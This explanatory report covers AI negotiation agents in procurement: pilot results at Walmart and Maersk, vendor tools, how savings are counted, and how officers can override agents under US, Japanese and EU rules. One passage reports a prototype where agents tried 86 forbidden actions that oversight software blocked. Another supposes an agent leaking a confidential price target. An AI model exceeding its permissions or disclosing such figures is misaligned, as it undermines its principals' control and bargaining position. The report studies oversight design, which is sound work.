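Walmart was already a Pactum customer in 2021, according to Fortune (2021). The best-documented results come from a three-month pilot at Walmart Canada, which Harvard Business Review described in November 2022. Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) quotes that account at length. The pilot involved 89 suppliers, five buyers, and staff from Walmart Canada's finance, treasury and legal departments. The suppliers were small and sold goods and services for Walmart's own use, such as fleet services, carts and other store equipment.

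The chatbot could offer these suppliers concessions in return for a better price or more time for Walmart to pay. Walmart had set limits on what the chatbot could concede on payment, termination and business growth, according to *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart* by ASCM, a trade association for supply chain managers. For example, a supplier might give a discount in exchange for 60 days' written notice before Walmart ended the contract.

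The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of suppliers, against a target of 20%, and negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. Talking Logistics reports the 64% as a share of the 100 suppliers invited, but ASCM reports it as a share of those that participated, so there were probably between 57 and 64 deals.

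A 1.5% saving on the bracket would be 0.15 a unit, or 3,000 a year. If the 1.5% covers only suppliers that agreed, the saving across all invited suppliers was closer to 1%, assuming they were of similar size. The longer payment terms are harder to value because neither account gives the old average. If Walmart had previously paid after 20 days, the extra 15 days would be worth 0.4% at the bracket buyer's interest rate of 0.8% a month. The result is easy to misread as an extension *by* 35 days, which would be worth 0.9%.

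Walmart had normally given these suppliers standard terms without negotiating, so the pilot mainly shows that negotiating is better than offering standard terms. A human buyer with enough time might have saved either more or less than 1.5%. That uncertainty matters little for tail spend, where nobody has time to negotiate, but the pilot is a poor reason to replace a buyer who already does.

Michael DeWitt, who was Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing, wrote the Harvard Business Review account with co-authors who included Remko van Hoek and Mary Lacity of the University of Arkansas. They had access to figures that an outsider would not have seen, but DeWitt was describing his own company's success.

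#### Later figures from Walmart

Walmart then extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. By then the chatbot was reaching agreement with 68% of suppliers and saving 3% on average, according to Forbes figures cited by ASCM. These figures cover more countries and a longer period than the pilot's 64% and 1.5%, which often appear beside them.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, which has data up to mid-2023, gives a third and still higher figure for Walmart's average chatbot savings, 7% to 10%. By then Walmart was also using the chatbot to negotiate with medium-sized suppliers. The figure may be higher because the software improved, because Walmart moved on to purchases with more room for a discount, or because it changed how it counted savings. The published accounts do not give enough detail to tell.

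The accounts also differ on what the chatbot was buying. According to the Harvard Business Review account, it was negotiating transport rates and some goods for resale by late 2022. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Walmart used it only for smaller equipment contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*.

### Maersk and Walmart International

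The larger figures cover several kinds of automated negotiation, including chatbots and electronic auctions. In an electronic auction, suppliers see how their bids rank and can lower them until the auction ends. All figures below are from MIT Sloan Management Review.

| Company | Purchases covered | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | $1 billion a year | 7–8% | manual negotiation |
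| Walmart International | over $7 billion | 5% or more in "additional value" | traditional negotiation |
| Walker's Shortbread | 90% of spending on raw ingredients, first half of 2023 | 1.5–7%, depending on the category | not stated |
| Grupo Herdez | some raw materials | about 8% on items such as spices and seeds | not stated |

If the percentages are right, Maersk saves $70 million to $80 million a year and Walmart International has gained at least $350 million. Comparing the results with manual negotiation is also a stricter test than the one in the pilot, because people had normally bargained over these purchases.

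But buyers chose which deals to automate. Maersk set each buyer a yearly target for electronic auctions and let them pick the deals that suited the format best, leaving out those with too few bidders. Walmart's buyers could opt out if they wrote down their reasons. So the automated purchases probably had the most competition, and a person could also have got a good price on them by inviting more bids. The researchers also drew their lessons from companies that had made the change successfully, so a company that tried and gave up would not appear in the table.

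Auctions also bring in more suppliers. Walmart has had up to 150 bidding in one auction, with several rounds in about two hours. At Walker's Shortbread, the number of qualified suppliers doubled in some categories. EuroChem's experience suggests that much of the gain might come from wider competition alone. Moving its tenders from a closed internal system to an open trading platform increased competition by more than 30% and saved about 9%, Ziganshina told Коммерсантъ. That is more than Maersk's 7% to 8%, and she credits the saving to wider competition rather than any AI negotiation.

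Maersk's early auctions all saved at least 10%, while recent savings have been 7% to 8%. The company began pushing auctions in 2009, during a slump in shipping, when many suppliers would have been short of work and ready to cut prices anyway. The first auction in a category may also remove an overpayment that has built up over years, a saving that later auctions can't repeat.

Maersk uses its chatbot mainly for inland transport, where there is too little traffic to justify an auction. The company chooses a supplier for each region in advance, and the chatbot negotiates when a job comes up. The 7% to 8% figure combines these negotiations with more than 10,000 auctions, so it is weak evidence of how well the chatbot bargains.

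The chatbots in the study were also quite different from the language models in the laboratory tests. They always made the same offers when given the same inputs, and they presented suppliers with alternatives that Maersk's or Walmart's staff had approved. The savings are therefore better evidence for letting code choose the price than for letting a language model choose it.

#### A hidden target with traffic lights

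Maersk has another tool that uses a target price much like a secret maximum. Buyers and the managers who need the goods agree on the target, which the supplier does not see. The supplier enters a price and gets a green light if it is competitive, amber if it is close and red if it is neither. The supplier then has a few days to talk to its own suppliers and try again. Maersk uses this tool even when only one supplier can do the job.

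With a target of 10.30 for the bracket, the first request of 11.20 would presumably be red. The supplier might try 10.70 and get amber, then 10.30 and get green. It would then have little reason to go lower, even if it could make the bracket for 10.10. The tool is useful against an inflated request, but a supplier can discover the target by lowering its price in small steps, even if nobody leaks it.

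#### Who approves the deal

Revilla and Saenz report that Maersk has a person approve the final agreement, but Walmart does not for its low-margin replenishment goods. They also found that Maersk's system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier, but they give no figures.

Walmart's staff make their decisions earlier. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, buyers and the managers who need the goods choose which suppliers the chatbots will approach and which trade-offs are acceptable, and then "the buyer steps out of the process."

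This difference makes the two companies' savings harder to compare. If Maersk's experts reject poor agreements, its savings partly reflect their judgement, whereas Walmart's depend more on how well people set the limits. Neither company has published how many agreements people rejected or later regretted.

### Suppliers' quotes to a chatbot

A supplier may quote software a different price than it would quote a person. Cui, Li and Zhang tested this in *AI and Procurement*, a field experiment with a Chinese company buying car accessories on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform. Female buyers, male buyers and a chatbot asked suppliers for prices. In one version, suppliers also received a message that an algorithm would help choose among them.

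Emory Business' *If we deploy automation without thinking strategically about intelligence* reports the average discounts, based on just under 4,000 quotes from about as many suppliers:

| Who asked | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 18.01% | 22.57% |
| Female buyers | 19.15% | 18.76% |
| Male buyers | 20.96% | 21.04% |

If these are discounts from a list price of 100, suppliers charged the plain chatbot 81.99 and male buyers 79.04, so the chatbot paid 3.7% more. This gap is more than twice the saving in Walmart's pilot. With the message, the chatbot's price fell to 77.43, the lowest in the experiment, while average prices for human buyers hardly changed.

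Cui thinks suppliers quoted the chatbot a higher price because they distrusted machines. She suggests they assumed that a simple chatbot did not know the market, and saw no relationship to build with it. But suppliers might also have expected that the chatbot had sent the same question to hundreds of others and was unlikely to order. The discounts alone don't show which explanation is right. Suppliers could also tell from the message that the buyer was comparing them on price, so it did more than make the chatbot seem clever.

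The bracket buyer should be careful about applying the 3.7%, because it comes from quotes by suppliers on a large public platform rather than from bargaining with a supplier that already has the contract. Walmart's chatbot also made the first offer instead of asking for a quote, and few small suppliers would ignore Walmart. The experiment also predates today's language-model agents, and suppliers may now expect more from software that writes to them.

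Still, the remedy takes almost no effort. If the buyer compares quotes with market data, its agent can say so when it asks for a price. The buyer could include this statement in half of its requests and see whether the quotes differ.

### What was on sale in 2026

Only about 5% of organisations had fully deployed AI across procurement, while 60% were planning or piloting it, according to a survey reported in *The Future Of Procurement* (2026) by AlixPartners, a consultancy that advises companies on such projects. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running AI negotiators at scale.

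#### Pactum and Zip

Pactum advertises an improvement of 2% to 7% on spending that buyers had not managed closely, which is in line with Walmart's various results. It also advertises a "45% average saving rate" on purchase requests, which more plausibly means that 45% of the negotiations produced some saving than that prices fell by 45%. The company also claims that buyers could save up to 8% on 70% of the requests that nobody has negotiated. It does not explain how it measured any of these figures.

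Pactum says its software must agree with a customer's own reviewers 99% of the time before it acts alone. This is a sensible test of whether the software follows company policy, but it does not test whether the prices are right. For example, software that matched the decisions of the Pentagon's officers 99% of the time would have approved nearly all of TransDigm's prices.

When a supplier requests a price increase, Pactum says its agent identifies the product's cost drivers, compares them with market indexes and works out how much of the increase the evidence supports. For the bracket, it might find support for an 8% increase rather than the 12% requested, which implies a price of 10.80. A buyer could use that as a maximum, although Pactum presents it as evidence for the negotiation.

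Zip, another software company, sells a Price Negotiation Agent that advises a person. It compares a quote with the buyer's past purchases and outside benchmarks, then suggests tactics, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive. A Zip marketing manager told Procurement Magazine (2025) that Cribl, a customer, was saving 12% to 15% per request and would probably save $3 million a year. Saving that much at those rates would require purchases of $20 million to $25 million a year. The manager did not say whether the savings were relative to the vendor's first quote or to what Cribl had paid before.

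#### Tools for retailers

Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes a tool from Duvo.ai, a European company, that reads suppliers' emails about price changes. The tool looks at the costs of commodities, manufacturing, labour, transport and packaging, adds an acceptable margin for the supplier, and produces a range of prices for each product. The top of that range is in effect a maximum price. The tool then tells the supplier which proposals the retailer accepts or rejects.

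If a supplier gets angry or rejects too many offers, the tool passes the conversation to the retailer. Tomas Cupr, Duvo's chief executive, said of the process that "you cannot expect this to be fully autonomous." His case for the tool is that retailers lack the staff to spend an hour researching each product.

Duvo's customers include Holland & Barrett in the UK and Heureka in the Czech Republic. It is unclear whether either retailer uses the part of Duvo's software that answers price requests, because the company also sells it for other jobs, such as checking invoices and preventing empty shelves. In its case study of the Rohlik Group, Duvo describes software that prepares annual supplier terms and routes them for approval, which is a different task from answering price requests.

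The Israeli company Gain sells an agent called Natalie that negotiates prices, contract terms and promotions with suppliers. Its co-founder Jason Busch told Modern Retail that many retailers focus on their best-selling products, and that Gain can negotiate with suppliers they may not have dealt with recently. Handling shelf life and spoilage is not yet one of Natalie's main uses, according to an interview published by IGD, so a grocer buying fresh food would have to add those costs to the prices Natalie negotiates before relying on them.

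#### Tools that estimate costs

Other products produce an estimate but do not negotiate. Beroe (2026) says its Inflation Watch software breaks a product down into costs, suggests how much weight each should have and gives every suggestion a confidence score. The buyer can change any suggestion. Siemens Energy, which helped develop the software, identified savings of more than $1 million in one quarter in a single raw material category. Beroe does not say how much of this Siemens Energy saved once it had negotiated with suppliers.

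Consultancies describe similar cases without naming the customers, so outsiders can't check the results. According to BCG, a retailer used AI to estimate its suppliers' costs and resisted millions of dollars in requested price increases. Bain & Company's *The rise of autonomous, intelligent procurement* describes an agricultural company whose tool produced a target price and a negotiating script for a large project, with savings of 3% to 5%.

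#### No published accuracy figures

No named company or public body appears to have published results for a tool that recommends a maximum price in response to a supplier's price request. The closest examples are Duvo's product in the private sector and the older Defense Logistics Agency system in the public sector. The agency's system, which approved one of TransDigm's excessive prices, compared an offer with past prices rather than assessing a requested increase.

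There also appear to be no published accuracy figures for the commercial tools, though companies can measure this kind of accuracy. According to CNews, EuroChem reports that its software for finding substitute parts in its warehouses is right up to 85% of the time, compared with barely 10% in the first version. There seems to be no equivalent figure for its market-price tool.

This may be partly because a mechanic can see whether a substitute part fits, but nobody can look up what a part should have cost. A vendor could still report how often suppliers accepted a price below the maximum, and how often a buyer refused a request and then paid more elsewhere.

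### Counting a saving

Suppose the buyer and the supplier settle on 10.90 for the bracket. The buyer can report this as a success or a failure:

| Baseline | Price | Result at 10.90 | Effect over 20,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's request | 11.20 | 0.30 lower | 6,000 saved |
| Last year's price | 10.00 | 0.90 higher | 18,000 more spent |
| Forecast from the commodity formula | 10.80 | 0.10 higher | 2,000 more than forecast |
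| The second supplier, including switching | 11.60 | 0.70 lower | 14,000 saved |

Purchasing departments usually call the 6,000 "cost avoidance". The saving is real if the buyer would otherwise have paid 11.20, but the company's accounts will still show that brackets cost more than last year.

The supplier can also inflate this kind of saving. If it expects to be bargained down, it can ask for 11.60 and settle at the same 10.90. The recorded saving rises from 0.30 to 0.70 a unit without costing the supplier anything. Both negotiators might be happy with this, especially if the buyer's bonus depends on recorded savings.

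Last year's price is harder to manipulate, but using it as the baseline gives the negotiator credit or blame for changes in market prices. If the bracket cost 10.00 last year and should now cost 9.40 because steel became cheaper, a settlement at 9.60 would count as a saving of 0.40 even though the buyer was overpaying by 0.20. A forecast corrects for this if it is accurate and nobody adjusts it after the negotiation.

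The choice of baseline can also decide what the software vendor earns. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Genuine Cable Group, an American company that was preparing to launch a negotiating chatbot in 2023, had agreed to pay its vendor a fee out of the savings. If a vendor took 20% of the saving on the brackets, it would earn 1,200 if the baseline were the request and nothing if it were last year's price. A buyer therefore has reason to settle the baseline before signing.

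Recorded savings can also exceed the money saved. A discount of 0.30 per bracket saves 6,000 only if the buyer orders all 20,000 brackets and the supplier invoices them at the new price. If the buyer orders 12,000, it saves 3,600. The costs of the software and the staff who run it must also be subtracted. Maersk, for instance, has support teams in six cities, and it is unclear whether the reported savings account for their cost.

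A fair trial would compare the agent with the company's usual process, which would avoid the need to choose a baseline. The company would randomly assign half of the incoming requests for price increases to the agent, then compare the average increase it agreed to pay in each half. Market movements would affect both halves equally, and so would inflated requests, at least until suppliers learned which kind of negotiator they would face.

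If agreed increases typically vary by 5 percentage points from one purchase to another, such a trial would need about 175 requests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 1.5 points. At the 20 to 30 requests a week that Pactum describes, that would take three to four months. Pactum's *Capture savings* suggests starting with a pilot of around 150 negotiations. With 75 negotiations in each half, that pilot could reliably detect only differences of about 2.3 points or more, so it could easily miss a gain as large as the one at Walmart Canada.

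## How far may an officer override the recommendation?

Suppose the agent has talked the bracket supplier down from 11.20 to 11.05, and the tool recommends paying no more than 11.03. The officer is willing to pay the extra 0.02. Whether the officer may do so depends on the company's rules for using the tool.

An officer might want to pay more than the maximum, hold out for less, reject the deal, stop the agent, or take over the talks. Many arrangements allow only some of these, so a buyer learns very little from a vendor's assurance that "a human can override it."

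| Arrangement | Pay more | Hold out for less | Reject the deal | Stop the agent | Take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No agent is bargaining | The officer already bargains |
| Written reasons | Yes, with reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second approver | Only if the approver agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard limit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the same limit |
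| No review before closing | Only by changing the settings first | Only by changing the settings first | No | Only before it closes | Only before it closes |

(These are typical versions. A company can combine them, for example by asking for reasons up to 11.20 and setting a hard limit at 11.60.)

### Advice only

When the tool's recommendation is only advisory, the officer can accept a price of 11.20, which costs 3,400 a year more than the recommended maximum, or refuse to go above 10.75.

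In a December 2026 interview with Kommersant, EuroChem's Olga Ziganshina refuses to hand decisions to AI, which leaves them with the buyers. The newspaper presents the interview as partly about who is responsible when AI recommends a product. A buyer who orders the wrong part on the software's advice is therefore presumably responsible for the mistake.

Her price tool gives a range instead of a maximum, so a buyer who sees 10.40 to 11.10 can settle at 11.10 without overriding anything. EuroChem's tool for finding substitute parts is easier to disagree with because it makes a specific suggestion. If the tool is 85% accurate, as EuroChem claims, a buyer who accepted every suggestion would accept a wrong part about one time in seven. According to CNews, more than 100 employees, from warehouse workers to department heads, helped check the data and suggestions in the early versions.

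The drawback of purely advisory recommendations is that they leave no record of how the buyer used them. If the bracket buyer pays 11.20, nobody can tell a year later whether the buyer had a good reason, disliked the software, or never opened it.

### Written reasons

A company can let the officer exceed the maximum price but ask for a reason. For example, the officer might write that the tool left out the cost of a breakdown, 0.80 a unit, and somebody could then add that cost to the tool's calculation.

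Most companies would ask for reasons only when an officer pays more than the maximum. This makes it easy to settle at the maximum even when it is too high. If the tool recommends a maximum of 11.03 and the supplier would have taken 10.60, an officer who settles at 11.03 doesn't have to explain why. A better rule would also require a one-sentence explanation whenever the officer accepts a price close to the maximum without making a counter-offer.

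#### The US contracting officer

The recent rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) kept a long-standing rule of this kind for US federal officers. Under the revised Part 15 in the government's *FAR Overhaul*, the contracting officer is "solely responsible for the final price agreement". The officer must set objectives before negotiating, but the agreed price may fall outside the opening position. An officer who does not follow a significant recommendation from an auditor or other specialist should record the reasons in the file.

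The record has to cover several other things too, including:

- the supplier's proposal, the government's objective and the position it reached
- the source and type of data behind a judgement based on price comparison
- the effect on the price, in figures where it is significant, of any direction from Congress, another agency or a senior official who would not normally take part

The last of these is unusual and sensible. A senior official who tells the officer buying the brackets to pay 11.20 to keep a supplier happy is also overriding the recommendation, and the file should record what that cost.

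It is unclear whether a pricing tool counts as a "specialist" under this rule, but an officer who ignores its recommendation would still be wise to write down why, since an auditor may later compare the two figures. Nobody may disclose the recommendations in the government's analysis to the supplier without the officer's agreement. An agent that mentions the tool's figure of 11.03 to a supplier without that agreement would break this rule and weaken the government's bargaining position.

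An officer cannot exceed the legal caps on fees. On a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, where the government pays the supplier's costs and an agreed fee, the law caps the fee at 10% of the estimated cost, or 15% for research and development. If the estimated cost is $1 million, an officer cannot agree to a $120,000 fee for ordinary work. Architects and engineers designing public works have a separate fee cap of 6% of the estimated construction cost.

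If a supplier insists on a price that the officer considers unreasonable, the officer must first try every authorised remedy, including looking for another source, and then refer the case to a higher level. If a supplier repeatedly refuses to provide required cost data, the officer must withhold the award or the price adjustment and refer the case. This second rule seems to fit TransDigm, but referring a case does not provide an alternative when there is only one supplier.

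Officers need to check which version of these rules applies to them, because Executive Order 14275, a presidential order, started a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). According to *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*, from the law firm Wiley, the government publishes revised parts first, takes comments on them and will write the final rules later. In the meantime, agencies adopt the new text through "deviations", formal permissions to depart from the published regulation. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* requires defence officers to use the revised text from 16 March 2026, but the final version could still differ.

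The contract may also prevent an officer from agreeing to a price increase. On 1 July 2026 the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, narrowed when a fixed-price contract may include a clause that adjusts the price for economic changes. National Law Review warns contractors that they may have fewer chances to revise their prices. If the bracket maker had a fixed-price contract without this clause, the officer might believe that steel costs justified an 8% increase and still have no basis for paying it.

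### A second approver above a threshold

Under this arrangement, the officer can accept a price of 11.05 alone but needs a colleague's agreement to accept a higher one. The officer can still do everything else alone, including refusing a deal or stopping the agent.

The threshold should depend on what the company commits to, not only on the unit price. Suppose the agent gets the bracket down to 10.70 by promising to buy from nobody else for five years. That price is well under the maximum, so it would pass a check on unit prices, even though the company has committed 1.07 million. If the company checks each purchase order separately, a buyer can also split one large order into several small ones that each stay below the threshold.

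*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a review at the point of commitment that would catch the five-year promise. The paper describes an architecture for software built around AI agents, and one of its two examples is a purchasing system. In that example, the buyer's agent negotiates freely until a supplier proposes a multi-year exclusive contract that exceeds the agent's authority. Separate software then intercepts the agent's recommendation and sends it to the procurement director with the terms, the evidence about the supplier, the market analysis and the rule that caused the referral. The director can approve, reject or modify the deal. Routine reorders go through without review.

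In this design, the company can require review of certain actions in advance, the agent can request a review when it is unsure, and the software that coordinates the agents can call for one when it detects an unusual pattern. For example, if an agent keeps accepting worse terms from new suppliers, the coordinating software can lower the amount that agent may commit without approval. The software cannot give itself or the agents more authority, because an ordinary fixed program checks every change against the company's rules, and only a separately authorised update can loosen those rules.

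Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran the purchasing example 50 times. The runs averaged 32 actions through outside tools and 9.3 requests for human review. In half of the runs, the agents could see tools they had no permission to use. The agents tried 86 forbidden actions, and the software blocked them all.

But a script approved every review automatically, so the prototype shows that the software can pause and wait for an answer, but didn't test how good a person's answer would be. If every price request caused 9.3 reviews, a team with 25 requests a week would have to deal with about 230. That is worrying because Luo and Leon-Garcia warn that people review less carefully when requests come too often or under time pressure. A buyer would do better with one review per deal, immediately before the company commits.

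Software can have trouble detecting when that moment has come. A fixed rule can compare 11.05 with 11.03, but "I think we can make 11.05 work" might be an acceptance or just encouragement. Luo and Leon-Garcia suggest using AI to judge ambiguous messages, and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. An order form that only the officer can send would remove the need for this judgment.

### A hard limit

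With a hard limit, the officer can push for a lower price, refuse the deal or take over the conversation, but cannot pay more than the limit. How strictly the limit binds the officer depends on who can change it in the settings. If an officer who wants to pay 11.65 can raise the limit from 11.60 to 11.70, the limit is effectively advice that takes an extra step to override. If only the finance director can change it, and is away until Monday, the company may lose a deal it wanted.

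#### Japan's predetermined price

Japan has put a hard limit into law. Before a ministry invites bids, officials set a predetermined price (*yotei kakaku*), and under Article 29-6 of the Public Accounting Act the contract goes to the lowest bidder at or below it. (The Act also allows officials to consider factors other than price in some cases.)

Japanese officials must use their judgement before they see the bids. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), the rules require them to consider actual market prices, supply and demand, the difficulty of the work, the quantity and the time allowed. Much the same list would be suitable for a pricing tool. Officials must also set a predetermined price for negotiated contracts, and should get quotes from at least two suppliers where they can.

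If every bid is too high, officials can ask the same firms to bid again. If that fails, they may negotiate with a single supplier, but the cabinet order that implements the Act forbids them to raise the original predetermined price. If the limit for the bracket were 10.70 and the supplier needed 10.80, the official would have to start a new procurement with a new limit, even if both agreed that 10.80 was reasonable.

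Nobody can override a badly set limit of this kind later, so the initial estimate matters more than it does in the US. The ministry's reviewers checked contracts that 251 government offices signed between April 2011 and September 2012, and found 120 cases in which officials needed to improve how they set the price. In 40 of them, mostly for services such as cleaning and waste disposal, officials had ignored evidence such as earlier purchases, market prices or what other offices paid.

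In another 15 cases, for services such as car leasing and health checks, officials had collected several quotes that differed by a factor of two or more and used the average. Suppose the bracket buyer got quotes of 9, 11 and 28. The average is 16, so a supplier could legally charge 15. A tool that averages whatever quotes it finds would make the same mistake. The reviewers did not choose these cases to estimate how common such errors are, and the contracts are now old.

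#### Bids close to the limit

Winning bids in Japan are often close to the predetermined price. Undated figures from 東京都, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, cover 4,848 contracts:

| Bidders | Contracts | Average winning bid, as a share of the predetermined price |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,241 | 97.0% |
| Two | 857 | 93.4% |
| Three or more | 2,750 | 89.1% |
| All | 4,848 | 91.9% |

On a bracket with a limit of 11.60, the price difference between having one bidder and having three or more would be 0.92 a unit, or about 18,000 a year. Competition may not explain all of that difference, because jobs with generous limits probably attract more bidders.

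Negotiated contracts end up even closer to the predetermined price. According to Shizuoka City's figures for construction, its 98 negotiated contracts in fiscal 2022 averaged 98.0% of that price, compared with 92.1% for open tenders. Cities follow a different law with a similar limit. In fiscal 2024 the average for negotiated contracts was 96.5%, but there were only six of them.

A bid at 97% doesn't prove anything improper, because construction firms can work from much the same cost tables as the officials, and a careful firm may arrive at nearly the same figure. Later rounds of bidding provide better evidence. Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, studied about 42,000 national construction auctions with a secret limit. When all the first bids were over the limit, the firms bid again.

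If two honest competitors bid almost the same amount in the first round, either might be lower in the second. If the same firm keeps coming out lowest, the others have probably agreed to let it win. Using this idea, Kawai and Nakabayashi identified more than 1,000 firms whose behaviour was inconsistent with competition. Those firms had won about 15,000 projects, 37% of the total. So although the law stopped officials from paying more than the limit, it could not stop firms from agreeing which of them would win with a bid just under it.

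Officials have more discretion over prices that are too low. They can investigate a bid that looks too low for the supplier to do the job properly when the contract is for construction, manufacturing or other commissioned work and its predetermined price is above 10 million yen. In a 2025 survey by Japan's finance ministry and its small business agency, 179 of the 197 public bodies had a procedure for such investigations for work other than construction. The bracket buyer could copy this by letting the agent accept any price between 9.40 and 11.60 and sending cheaper offers to an officer.

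Japan's upper limit has critics. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2024) has discussed the need to revise the predetermined-price system for more than a decade, and one of its committees met 25 times to work on alternatives for public works. But an inflexible limit protects officials from pressure to pay more. A US officer can more easily correct a bad estimate but is more exposed to that pressure.

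### No review before the deal closes

At one extreme, people make all their decisions before the negotiation starts. Vendr, which negotiates software purchases and is now part of Vertice, tells customers they can review the strategy and target price before its agent sends anything. After that, Vendr says, "you just watch the savings roll in" while it bargains with the supplier by email.

This gives the officer a real choice, but only at the start. An officer who thinks a target of 10.30 is too aggressive can change it, and one who wants to keep the supplier out of the process can refuse to begin. But the officer cannot know at that stage that the supplier will offer 10.60 with a two-year commitment. Vendr mentions "human oversight" up to the final terms without explaining who provides it, so customers should ask whether they can pause the emails and whether they have to sign before a deal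 is binding.

Pactum (2026) gives buyers a choice even earlier in the process. When a purchase request comes in, its software checks contract terms, preferred suppliers and approved price lists, and can either correct an error itself or show it to the buyer. The buyer can then negotiate personally or leave it to the agents, which Pactum says are authorized to close deals within the customer's "guardrails". Its announcement does not list them, but Walmart's limits on payment terms and termination are examples of what a customer can set.

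The software's automatic corrections can also override an officer. If it replaces the 11.20 on a request with 10.00 from an approved price list, it may be fixing a typing mistake or cancelling a price rise that the officer accepted the day before. A buyer therefore needs to see which figures the software has changed.

When nobody reviews individual deals, an officer who disagrees with the maximum price can only change the settings for the next deal. The officer might lower the maximum from 11.60 to 11.20, take the bracket maker off the list, or switch off the agent. That is enough when each deal is worth 200, but it is a poor arrangement for a five-year contract.

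### When an override comes too late

If the buyer's agent writes "we accept 11.55" at 2 a.m., the supplier's agent confirms, and the officer first reads the exchange at 9 a.m., the officer probably can no longer override the acceptance in most of the United States.

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. An agent and a person can also form one. The parties must have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from their behavior. New York has its own statute, and federal law also prevents a party from rejecting a contract solely because software helped to form it.

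Ordinary contract law still determines whether the messages amounted to an offer and an acceptance. The buyer can therefore protect itself by telling the supplier, before the talks start, that no price is binding until a named officer confirms it in writing. The 11.55 would then be a proposal, and the officer could reject it at nine o'clock. Without that notice, a company that has let its agent agree prices for months would struggle to argue that the supplier should have doubted the agent's authority. The US government faces less risk because normally only people with actual authority can bind it.

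The Act lets a person cancel the result of a mistake made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, which usually helps the supplier rather than the buyer. The software must have given no chance to correct the mistake, and the person must act promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. A salesperson who types 1.12 instead of 11.20 might qualify. The bracket buyer cannot use this rule to undo a bad price that its own agent agreed to.

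In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may choose to enact. It prevents a party from denying a contract's validity merely because no person reviewed it. Between the two sides, the agent's actions count as those of whoever used it for that purpose, unless the sides have agreed on another procedure for attributing them.

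The Model Law also bars the supplier from relying on an action by the buyer's agent if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. This may protect a buyer whose agent agrees to 118.00 instead of 11.80, since the supplier ought to realise that something has gone wrong, though a limit in code would have caught that error anyway. It does not protect a buyer whose agent agrees to 11.55 when it could have had 10.90, because the supplier has only bargained well.

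#### Stopping the agent is not enough

A stop button on the officer's screen prevents the agent from sending new messages but does not withdraw offers already sent. If the agent offered a price of 11.30 on Monday and the officer switches it off on Tuesday, the supplier can still accept on Wednesday unless the buyer has withdrawn the offer. The button should also send the supplier a withdrawal notice, and whoever takes over the talks should first check which offers are still open.

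An officer may not be able to withdraw an offer the agent has already made. Under the sales law of most US states, a business that promises in a signed message to keep an offer open may have to do so for the stated time, up to three months, even if the other side paid nothing for the promise. An electronic signature can be enough. If the agent adds "this offer is good until Friday" to a message, the officer may be unable to change the price on Thursday.

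After the deal closes, the officer can cancel only on the terms in the contract. The agent may have negotiated those terms too, as Walmart Canada's chatbot could. If the bracket agent had agreed to 11.55 per bracket and 60 days' notice, and the officer could get the same brackets elsewhere for 10.90, the company would overpay by about 2,100 during the notice period. A company that relies on cancellation to undo bad deals should not let the agent negotiate the cancellation terms.

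PYMNTS likewise reports that AI-negotiated deals at Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone are already binding, while companies are still working out how to govern the agents.

### Does EU law require an override?

The officer's powers closely resemble those in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Designers must also help that person stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

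But Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and a tool that sets a maximum price for steel brackets will not normally be one. The Act counts AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves a purpose on a list, which covers areas such as education, employment, credit and policing but not buying goods from companies.

Purchasing software that selects individual freelancers could fall under the employment category, which covers the recruitment and selection of people and also refers to access to self-employment. If a tool checks the creditworthiness of a one-person supplier before recommending a price, that check might count as credit scoring. A tool used to buy programmers' time from large agencies, as the company in *Negotiation Buddy* does, is less likely to be covered than one that compares the programmers themselves.

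Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk tools effectively, but even for these tools it does not require a person to approve every price. In many cases, a company could provide this oversight by monitoring the results and keeping the power to intervene.

#### Sole traders

A supplier who trades under their own name, such as a self-employed welder, may have a separate right under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects people from some decisions made solely by automated means. Article 22 protects only individuals, so a supplier that trades as a company cannot use it.

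If the buyer's software refuses the welder's price of 11.20 and ends the contract without anyone reviewing the decision, she would have to show two things to challenge that decision. It must have used her personal data, and it must have had a legal effect on her or affected her to a similar degree. Her case would be strong if the contract provided most of her income, but not if the software had only refused her an extra 0.15 on a small order.

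The buyer could reply that it needed an automated decision to enter into or carry out the contract, which is one of the exceptions. It would have to show a real need, which is hard if an officer could have reviewed the request in five minutes. Even if the exception applies, the welder can ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. That person must be able to override the recommendation but doesn't have to agree to 11.20.

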